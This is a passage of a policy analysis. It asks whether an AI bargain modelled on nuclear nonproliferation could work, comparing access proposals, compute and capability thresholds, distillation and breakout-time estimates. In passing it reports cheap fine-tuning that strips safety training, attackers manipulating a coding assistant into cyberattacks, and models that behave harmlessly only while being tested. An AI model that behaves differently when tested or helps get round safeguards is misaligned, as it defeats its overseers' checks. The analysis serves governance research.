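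According to MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles, a state would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year, the coalition could act to ensure that the state kept no capacity to develop superintelligence, and the state would have to cooperate. On paper, these terms address O'Keefe's concern that a state might leave with the technology it had received, but they would be much harder to enforce against a state that had decided to break the rules.

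Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement. They suggest modest first steps, such as a promise by the United States and China not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

### How firm are the promises?

The six proposals that ask for something in return compare as follows:

| Proposal | What it supplies | What the recipient gives | How others check | Treatment of outsiders |
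|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | A choice of models, compute, training or cash | Safety regulation and help with export controls | Inspections, peer review and intelligence | No chips; high-risk models only on members' terms |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to import advanced chips | Regulation that meets common safeguards | Chip registry, audits and inspections | No large chip imports until they comply |
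| Jurisdictional certification | Permission to trade in AI goods and chips | Regulation that meets common standards | Assessment of each government's system | Trade restrictions |
| Allied training project | Use of a joint model, possibly its weights | Money and resources; later, perhaps, separate frontier projects | Monitoring of licence holders | Adversaries excluded |
| Amodei's coalition | Unspecified benefits of AI | Political support; from adversaries, an end to competition | Not specified | Isolation and denial of chips |
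| MIRI's draft | Continued use of existing AI and easier chip purchases | Large-scale training and some research | Inspectors, chip tracking and intelligence | No chips; attempts at superintelligence may bring sanctions or force |

A real guarantee would specify how much access a recipient would get, from whom, at what price, and what could cause the recipient to lose it. None of these proposals specifies all four.

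*Chips for Peace* comes closest to guaranteed access because it would create a duty to share, not just permission to trade. But O'Keefe leaves the amounts to negotiation and warns that arms control agreements have often struggled for money. Foreign aid is also a discouraging precedent. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7 percent of national income. A promise to share AI would need a firmer source of funding than an annual decision by each supplier's parliament.

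The Secure Chips Agreement and jurisdictional certification offer something narrower. A state that met the published standard could expect suppliers not to block its purchases on safety grounds. This predictability could be much more valuable to a rich country that wants to build data centres than to a poor one. Suppliers would not have to sell at an affordable price, and they might still refuse for other reasons. O'Keefe suggests that countries coordinating export controls could formalise their cooperation with procedures to restrain the most powerful members. Recipients would want similar protection against sudden refusals.

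MIRI's draft is the only one of the six written out as a treaty, so its promises are easier to examine. The preamble refers to "seeking to preserve access" to AI's benefits, which is even weaker than the duty to "facilitate" exchange in Article IV. Chip sales between members would carry a presumption of approval but still need authorisation, and the United States or China could veto the decision. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible reward for joining, but MIRI's summary of the articles includes no obligation to provide it.

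Access under the other two proposals would be at the supplier's discretion. Amodei's coalition would decide whom to reward and how. In the allied project, partners could negotiate terms before investing, and their control over parts of the chip supply chain might make Washington keep those terms. But a country with nothing the project needed would have no comparable protection.

### Regulation or abstention?

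O'Keefe, Belfield's chip agreement and Trager and colleagues all ask for regulation, which has practical advantages over a promise not to train frontier models. Most countries cannot afford to train one, so the promise would require little of them and gain the supplier little. They could still cause trouble by letting foreign companies build data centres under lax rules, becoming what Belfield calls "compute havens", by analogy with tax havens. Regulation addresses this problem directly. Governments may also find it easier to accept safety rules that apply to everyone than a permanent ban that applies only to some.

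Regulation works less well when the government itself wants to build a model. O'Keefe acknowledges that *Chips for Peace* probably depends on private companies doing most frontier development and on governments regulating them in good faith. A country of thirty million people that was planning a national model could join, pass the required laws and continue with its plan while receiving help from the states it hoped to catch up with. A supplier that wanted the country to give up the model would have to negotiate that separately and offer more in return.

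MIRI's draft does require states to forgo frontier development. Because this applies to suppliers too, the draft avoids some of the resentment that the NPT's two classes of states have caused. The United States and China would keep their vetoes but give up frontier training, so they would have no better models to offer in later years. A recipient could count on the AI that existed when the agreement began, along with smaller models and specialised systems, but not on regular access to more capable AI, which is much of what makes the other offers attractive.

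## Can peaceful AI be told apart from dangerous AI?

A bargain that permits some AI and forbids the rest needs a boundary that both sides can check. For uranium, inspectors can take a sample, measure the share of uranium-235 and compare it with an agreed limit, such as the 3.67 percent in the 2015 Iran deal. Hatz and her co-author see the lack of a similar "weapons-grade" measure for AI as a basic obstacle to copying Atoms for Peace. They add that verifying the safety of an advanced AI system is currently very hard, so a recipient would struggle to prove that its model was permitted.

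Drafters could try to distinguish peaceful AI from dangerous AI by training compute, by the abilities a model shows in tests, by whether the system is narrow or general, or by the use its owner declares.

### Safe and dangerous activities in 1946

The line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology was also uncertain at first. In March 1946, before any country had a nuclear power station, the US State Department published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a plan for the international control of atomic energy that Robert Oppenheimer helped write. The report proposed giving an international agency a monopoly on "dangerous" activities and leaving "safe" ones to countries and companies. An activity was dangerous if it solved any of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, or building the weapon. Uranium mining and enrichment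 were therefore both dangerous, though neither produces a bomb by itself. Safe activities, such as the use of radioactive tracers in medicine, could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever the operator intended.

Power reactors were harder to classify. The consultants hoped to make some of them safe by "denaturing" the fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope of the same element. The mixture would still work in a reactor but would be hard to use in a bomb, and ordinary chemistry could not separate the two isotopes. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

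Some of the public took denaturing for a complete solution. On 9 April the State Department released a correction by twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, who said that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had the plant, it would need only months.

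Denaturing has worked better for uranium than for plutonium. Reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent is in effect denatured, but the plutonium-240 in spent fuel doesn't prevent the plutonium from being used in a bomb.

The consultants warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to keep re-examining it would not deserve confidence. But they had an advantage that nobody drawing a line for AI has, because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. If atomic energy could have come from clay or iron, they wrote, protecting against its misuse would have been "vastly more difficult".

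Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a little like denaturing uranium, but much easier to undo. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that fine-tuning removes controls built into a model, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute for fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of that used in the initial training. A state that held the weights would need some chips and a few engineers to undo the training, rather than the industrial plant it would need for denatured uranium.

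### Training compute

Training compute is the most popular candidate for a dividing line. A government can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, and the chips for a very large training run are hard to hide. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until the president revoked it in 2025.

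Proposals differ on where a treaty should set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them, and only four give a figure above which they would ban training. MIRI's is the lowest at 10²⁴ FLOP, another is 10²⁵, and two are 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's.

Any such figure soon goes out of date, and the compute needed for a given ability may be falling faster than the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cited. In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Anson Ho guesses that it falls about tenfold a year, and gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reached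 each level of ability with the least compute.

To keep forbidding the same abilities, regulators would have to lower the threshold at the same rate. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a threshold that starts at T must be T / rᵗ after t years. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, Ho's range gives:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after one year | Threshold after three years |
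|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Tenfold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

After three years, the highest figure is more than 15,000 times the lowest. In the middle case, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could do in about a week what once needed a large data centre.

That is probably too pessimistic for small clusters. Ho points out that the estimates come from patchy data and that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one experiment, the design behind current language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. A state with a few chips may therefore gain from new methods more slowly than the headline rate. But regulators would still have to lower the threshold without knowing by how much. Kamel (2024) concluded in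 *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that an AI version of the IAEA's "significant quantity" would always be changing.

Compute thresholds also miss gains that need little or no extra training. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might need only 10²⁴ in one that works on each answer for longer or makes many attempts. None of the European, American and British rules in Ansari's survey covers this. Thresholds can also miss distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with about 3 percent of its training compute.

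Ansari still considers thresholds useful as a first screen, and that seems right. Inspectors can use a compute threshold to identify which training runs deserve attention, but they need another test to decide whether the resulting model is dangerous.

### Measured capability

The limit could instead be based on tests of what a model can do. A test of whether it can break into computer networks would identify a dangerous model even if its developer had used little compute. Such a limit would also last longer, since an ability to cause serious harm remains dangerous when it takes less compute to develop.

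Testing is the weak point in telling peaceful AI apart from dangerous AI. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) reports that in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it.

Tests can also become too easy. The non-profit METR measures the longest software tasks that a model can finish on its own at least half the time, counted in hours of expert work. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, but warned that its tasks could not give reliable results above 16. OpenAI describes its own test results as a lower bound, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. Unlike uranium, a model might also behave harmlessly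 only while inspectors are testing it, because models have become better at telling tests from real use.

Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the line. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "under a very literal reading", but judged that the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. The company rewrote the threshold in May. The French non-profit CeSIA objected that a safety threshold sets no real minimum if each company can change it. Anthropic may have been correcting bad wording, but a state that rewrote a treaty threshold in this way would be judging its own compliance.

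### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system does one kind of task, such as finding tumours in scans, while a general one can write code, translate laws and answer questions about chemistry. A rule based on this difference would permit many useful systems with little dispute. MIRI's draft takes this approach in its exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars, which an executive council would approve by a two-thirds vote.

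Inspectors would also find narrow systems easier to check. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, includes a lesson from a Cold War missile treaty that permitted and restricted systems should be technically distinguishable. An AI trained only on medical scans and able to output only a diagnosis comes close to meeting this condition.

Some narrow systems are still dangerous. A model that helps chemists avoid toxic molecules when designing drugs can also help someone search for them. The bigger problem is that general models provide much of what recipients want. An agreement limited to narrow systems would be safer, but the country of thirty million people that gave up its national model would get tools for a few hospital departments and little for its ministries and firms. The category of narrow systems should remain useful for longer than a compute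 threshold, though it will cover less of what people use if general models keep taking over specialised work.

### Declared use

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates AI by purpose. A system for sorting job applications or scoring credit faces stricter rules than one for an everyday task, whatever model it runs on. Such rules rarely become outdated, because the purpose stays the same when the technology changes. This approach works reasonably well for companies that keep records and fear fines.

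A declaration of use is worth much less when it comes from a state that may want a forbidden ability. The 1946 consultants wanted safety that did not depend on the operator's intentions, and a declaration is only a statement of those intentions. India's promise of peaceful use did not prevent its 1974 test. Inspectors at a reactor, though, can at least check whether the expected fuel is there.

### One model for defence and attack

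Cybersecurity in 2026 showed how little may separate a peaceful use of AI from a harmful one. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to several dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Some of the flaws the model found had survived decades of human review.

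Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skills to its general ability to write code and reason. Those dangerous skills are hard to remove without also making the model worse at ordinary programming, because repairing a program and attacking it both begin with looking for its flaws.

To turn fuel from the power reactor of 1946 into a weapon, a state would have to shut the reactor down, extract the fuel, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturing isotope, and build the bomb. Inspectors might notice at any stage. A general model with strong cyber skills, by contrast, needs no conversion. The user only has to ask for something different and get past the model's safeguards, so breakout time hardly applies.

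This has already happened with a less capable model. In September 2025, according to Anthropic's account quoted in SecurityWeek, the company detected an espionage campaign in which attackers manipulated its commercial coding tool into carrying out cyberattacks. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They did not have to train their own model. A recipient could therefore use a supplied model to do harm even if the supplier kept the weights secret and the recipient kept its promise to forgo frontier development.

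In June Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Filters have to stop attackers without stopping defenders, who often make similar requests. In October the company opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify. This approach distinguishes between users instead of between models. It makes sense for a bank's security team, but a government may run both the office that protects its hospitals and an intelligence service that breaks into other countries' networks. The supplier would have to monitor how the government used the model as well as check who was asking.

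The case also shows a gap in the promise to forgo frontier development. The promise bars a recipient from matching the best existing models, so the limit rises as those models improve, and abilities that used to be forbidden become permitted even if they are still dangerous. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Once such models are well behind the frontier, a recipient could train one without breaking its promise. An agreement meant to prevent harm would also need fixed limits on particular abilities.

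### Is nonproliferation the wrong frame?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue against seeking a nuclear-style line between peaceful and dangerous AI. They describe the nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition, but Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, because a few firms dominate their design and manufacture and they are harder to copy than models and methods. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own.

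They also argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb, and that even a crude first bomb changes a country's position at once, while AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. They prefer to build on national regulators and on international bodies that set standards for fields such as aviation and telecommunications.

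A limit can be set on something that changes gradually. Uranium enrichment is gradual, and nothing sudden happens at 20 percent, but governments chose that figure and can enforce it because the scale stays the same and everyone measures it the same way. The stronger objection is that a limit on AI may not be worth enforcing. Keeping a country from its first bomb can justify intrusive inspections and a lot of lost trade, but keeping it from a slightly better chatbot can't. A strict limit makes sense only for an ability that would by itself give a state dangerous new power. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might do this, although they call it ambiguous and unproven. Some cyber abilities may be closer to providing such power than they expected in June 2025.

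The claim that AI is easy to copy is largely right about trained models. Barnett, who works at MIRI, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. The weights of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But Barnett sees these facts as a reason for governments to act at the training stage, while developers still need a lot of hardware, because nobody can reliably control a dangerous model once it exists. That argument holds only while training remains expensive.

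Standards bodies are limited because they mainly help those who want to use a technology safely. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that national standards work less well when governments compete by weakening them. For powerful technologies with military uses, the only multilateral approach they find with a strong historical precedent is nonproliferation combined with norms about use. But they think AI may make that approach less effective, and that it is too early to choose between it and the alternatives.

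Hatz replies to critics of the nuclear comparison that it can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology aren't closely alike, since it also helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't show that an AI version of Article IV would work.

### Commitments that depend on tests

Hatz and her co-author suggest tying the bargain to dangerous abilities instead of hardware. They use if-then commitments. As the Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains, these require a developer to have certain protections in place if its model has a certain ability. Development continues unless tests find one of the abilities listed in advance.

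In a guaranteed-access agreement, the trigger for restrictions might be a model's ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. A recipient whose model had this ability would have to stop training, secure the weights and admit inspectors. Until then, it could build what it liked, so the agreement would restrict it less than a ban on frontier development. The same triggers could apply to supplier states, so the agreement would not need to hold recipients permanently to stricter rules.

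Testing may come too late, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Barnett argues that once a state has trained a dangerous model, it may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. Triggers would therefore have to be set well below the dangerous level, and testing would have to start during training. The triggers would not have to be exact, because a cautious limit can still serve its purpose if it leaves other governments time to respond, although it denies the recipient some harmless uses.

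The agreement does not have to depend on a single test. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining compute thresholds with limits on what users may ask a model and checks on who can reach frontier systems through the cloud, because evading all of these is harder than evading one. An agency could use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide who may use them. It would also have to keep revising any limits on spending or computing time, because the price of a given level of performance on standard tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

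No such agency exists yet. Leaders from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a call by Finland and Norway for an institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. But as Bello points out, states cannot act together on a threshold unless they have defined it and know when someone has crossed it.

Frequent revision would also change the deal for recipients. If a state accepts a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and the compute needed to reach the forbidden abilities falls tenfold in a year, the agency would have to lower the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP to keep pace. Some training runs that were legal when the state signed would then break the agreement, even though the forbidden abilities had not changed. The state would have good reason to demand a vote on each revision, but suppliers could reasonably worry that recipients would vote to keep the limit too high.

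## What could a state build with the access it was given?

Suppose the country of thirty million people signs an agreement, complies fully for six years and then gives notice to leave. Its supplier can close the country's accounts the same day but cannot take back what the country has learned, copied or installed. How soon the country could train a frontier model depends largely on what it still has.

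What a state could build depends heavily on the kind of access it was given. A hospital that used a diagnostic program keeps very little when access ends, while a ministry that took delivery of 10,000 chips still has a data centre.

### Applications, models and fine-tuning on the supplier's servers

A finished application, such as a program that reads scans or translates court documents, is the safest thing to share. If the supplier withdraws a scan reader, a hospital that used it is left with only its past diagnoses and doctors who know how to work with such a tool. Nobody in the country has examined the underlying model or come any closer to training one.

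Access through an API gives the recipient more to build with, because its programmers can ask the model for anything the supplier permits and keep the answers. Most of these will be letters, summaries and ordinary software. Some may be code for training other models, and that code will keep working after the supplier withdraws. A large enough collection of answers can also serve as training data.

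To fine-tune a model on the supplier's servers, the recipient sends examples of the work it wants done. The supplier trains a copy of its model on them and keeps the result. A country that leaves loses the adapted model but keeps the examples, and its engineers know which ones worked, so they could quickly adapt another model to replace a service such as a tax assistant. This would do little for a frontier project, because adapting a model can take as little as a millionth of the original training compute and doesn't teach engineers how to do the original training.

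The greater danger of fine-tuning is that it can weaken or remove a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which fine-tuning that cost less than $0.20 compromised a model's safety training. The fine-tuning worked on Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, and also on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that someone with the weights could still remove such safeguards within minutes.

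This kind of fine-tuning unlocks abilities that the model already had but that its developer had trained it to withhold. It therefore brings a recipient closer to a forbidden use, but not to training a frontier model of its own. The supplier can inspect the training examples, test the adapted model and delete it when the fine-tuning runs on the supplier's servers, but not once the recipient holds the weights. European law doesn't make up for this loss of control. As Gomes points out, the EU's guidelines give someone who modifies a model the duties of a provider only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little compute to count.

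### Distillation

A customer can also use a supplier's model to train one of its own. In an advisory of 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. They alleged that Chinese firms had used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to draw on the leading American models since at least late 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, which covers the advisory, also reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to users associated with Alibaba, and more than 23 million to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot at the end of September (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

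China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that the method is legitimate when developers use it appropriately, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of permission. For an access agreement, the amount of ability transferred matters more than whether the developer gave permission.

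The evidence on what a state could build with access to another country's models is thin. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It finds that Chinese organisations are using the output of American models to train their own, a practice known as distillation, in increasingly sophisticated ways. The practice is clearly widespread, but its effect is hard to measure. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, compares the two countries' best models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers also made real advances of their own, and that these cannot be separated from the gains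 due to distillation using test scores alone.

The compute involved is small. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges yielded a thousand tokens, and a developer trained a model with 100 billion weights on all of them:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10²² FLOP

That is 1.5 percent of the compute used for the model's original training in the earlier example, and a thousand chips could supply it in under three days. It is also slightly below the limit that MIRI's draft sets on further training of existing models, though inspectors would have to approve the training.

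Distillation has limits, however. The student model must already be competent, it learns mainly the skills shown in the collected answers, and it will seldom surpass its teacher by copying. To keep up, it also needs a new teacher whenever the frontier moves. According to SCSP, the Chinese developer MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. A recipient that left an agreement would keep its student model but lose access to later teachers, so distillation leaves it somewhat dependent on the supplier, like a country that imports reactor fuel.

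A recipient state would have one advantage over the companies in the advisory, because it could easily hide a distillation project among its population's everyday requests. If each of thirty million people sent five requests a day, the country would produce 150 million exchanges daily, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's associates in three months. Most of those exchanges would make poor training data. Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. A government with a whole country's traffic could make up for some of that reduction by collecting for longer.

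### Rented compute and chips at home

Renting raw computing time is a little like sending one's own uranium to someone else's enrichment plant, in that the customer gets the product but not the plant. A state that rents 10,000 chips for three months can train a model, download the weights and let the lease expire, and its engineers will have practiced on a large cluster. The supplier can at least see how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and it can decline to renew the lease.

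A state that leaves the agreement could keep the chips on its soil and use them for forbidden training without altering them. Chips lose value as they wear out and newer generations outperform them, but a state that left soon after receiving a large shipment could still have several years of use from it.

Most countries have very little of this hardware. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent, which leaves around a tenth for everyone else. Gomes also cites a 2024 study that found only 30 countries had public cloud data centres offering AI chips. A shipment that looks modest to an American supplier could therefore multiply the amount of hardware a recipient has.

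### Breakout time for a training run

For uranium, analysts divide the separative work still needed by the capacity of the plant. A similar calculation for AI divides the training compute by what the chips can do in a day. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, might run at 40 percent of that speed during a large training run. With 10,000 of them, a state has:

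10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day

The B200, a later Nvidia chip that cloud companies were renting out by October 2025, is a little over twice as fast at the same numerical precision. The largest models of 2026 probably took around 10²⁷ FLOP, though their developers don't publish the figure. With those numbers, the times are:

| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP (about the 2026 frontier) |
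|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 B200s | 3 hours | 13 days | 129 days |

Some capable models fall in the middle of this range. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A country with 10,000 H100s could do that much computation in less than two weeks.

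If the model with 100 billion weights produced 20,000 tokens a day for each of thirty million people, it would use 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP a day. That many tokens is generous for conversation but modest for longer tasks. Chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed when answering questions than when training, and at 10 percent of peak the country would need about 14,000 H100s for these permitted uses. If it switched them all to training, it would pass MIRI's ceiling in about two days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly seven months, and 10²⁷ more than five years, by which time the chips would be obsolete.

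This is less alarming than the equivalent result for uranium, where a plant that can fuel one large reactor can produce enough material for a bomb in days. Chips sufficient for a national service would not let a medium-sized country match the frontier quickly, but they would let it reach a limit set below the frontier almost at once. Whether a given shipment is harmless or intolerable could therefore depend on where the agreement sets its limit.

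The calculation omits several things, most of which would lengthen the times. Chips have to exchange results constantly during training, and a data centre built to answer questions may not have fast enough connections between them. The state also needs trillions of tokens of good data and people who can keep thousands of machines working together for months. Those people will use up compute on experiments and failed runs before the final one. Unless the state had spare capacity, hospitals and ministries would be without the chips meant for them during all this work.

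Better training methods work in the other direction, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. A state with 10,000 H100s could then train it in 32 days instead of 290 without buying more chips, so an inspector who counted only chips would not detect the change.

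There is no accepted way to combine all this into one number. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions, including how long a state would take to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI ability from different starting points. The 2015 nuclear deal tried to keep Iran a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Negotiators who wanted to keep a recipient a year away from a forbidden model would first have to agree on how to estimate that time.

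### Weights and engineers

A state that receives a model's weights can keep them for good, but how much they matter depends on the model. If the supplier hands over its best model, the recipient has a frontier model without having to build one, and may still have kept its promise not to train one. If the supplier hands over an older model, the recipient saves the cost of the initial training and has a starting point for further training. That may add little to what it could have downloaded for free, since developers already publish the weights of models not far behind the best.

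A country that can run someone else's model still may not be able to train its own. Gomes makes this point against the view that falling prices will close the gap between rich and poor countries. Prices have fallen fastest for running finished models, while the hardware for advanced training has become more concentrated. But a country that holds a model's weights can generate as many answers as its chips allow and train other models on them, without a supplier monitoring its use.

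It is harder to estimate how much trained people add to a state's capability. A course on installing models and adapting them to local languages teaches skills that thousands of companies already have. Working on a frontier training run teaches much rarer skills, such as recognising early that a run is going wrong and knowing what to change. Chinese technicians gave Pakistan the same kind of practical knowledge about centrifuges. Engineers with frontier training experience can teach their colleagues, but they still need chips, and some will emigrate for better pay. Training therefore increases a state's latent capability most when the state already has the hardware.

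Ranked by how much latent capability they leave behind, from least to most, the forms of access come out roughly as follows:

| Form of access | What the recipient keeps if it leaves | How far it shortens the path to a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished applications | Past results and experienced users | Hardly at all |
| Fine-tuning on the supplier's servers | Its examples and some practice in adapting models | Very little |
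| Weights of an older model | A working model it can alter | Little, if similar weights are free to download |
| A model on the supplier's servers | Answers, code and any model distilled from them | Somewhat, and more as models improve at AI research |
| Rented compute | Any model it trained, and the experience | Considerably, if the supplier allows large jobs |
| Training in frontier methods | Skilled people | A great deal, if the state has chips |
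| Chips in large numbers | The chips, for a few years | A great deal, if the state has skilled people |
| Weights of a frontier model | The model | It has already arrived |

This ranking is a judgement, and quantity can change it. A hundred chips matter less than a month's lease on 50,000. The place of models on the supplier's servers is the least certain, because such models have begun to do part of the work of building their successors.

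### AI that helps to build AI

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. By November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

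Anthropic's figures are broadly similar, though they measure something different. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that in August Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, collaborated on more than 90 percent, and worked fully autonomously on none of it. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform.

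These are measures of activity, and a company could produce three times as much code without making faster progress. To look for an effect on the models themselves, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and examined internal data on released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors.

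Even the lowest of these figures would matter for an access agreement. A recipient's engineers could ask a supplied model to write training code, find out why a run had failed or suggest a more efficient design. Little of this would look unusual, since debugging a training program is much like debugging any other program. If the supplier later cut off the model, the engineers would still have the code, the results and whatever they had learned.

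The price of running AI agents would not deter a government. According to Kahn, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents in August, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. At those rates, a national team of fifty people working 250 days a year would spend between $7.5 million and about $90 million annually, far less than a frontier data centre costs.

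Nuclear energy has no close parallel to a research model. Reactor fuel does not help a country work out how to design centrifuges, extract plutonium or build a weapon. The nearest equivalent is a foreign technician, who brings knowledge and solves problems on the spot. But suppliers can send only a limited number of technicians, and they know when one is helping with a centrifuge. A model can help thousands of people at once, and its supplier may not know what the work is for.

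The lesson from nuclear assistance, that products are safer to share than the means of production, is harder to apply to AI. If a supplier's model can do a large part of AI research, some of its answers can help a state develop its own AI and so count as means of production, even though the weights never leave the supplier's servers. An agreement that treated all API access as the equivalent of nuclear fuel would wrongly class those answers as products.

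Recipients would get less out of such a model than its developer does, though. Research agents need chips to test their ideas, and a state with a few thousand chips will soon have more ideas than it can test. The leading companies also use unreleased models that are better than the ones they sell. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that these companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers do. A supplier might double its own pace of research while speeding up its recipients' research only slightly.

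### Would a state far behind stay behind?

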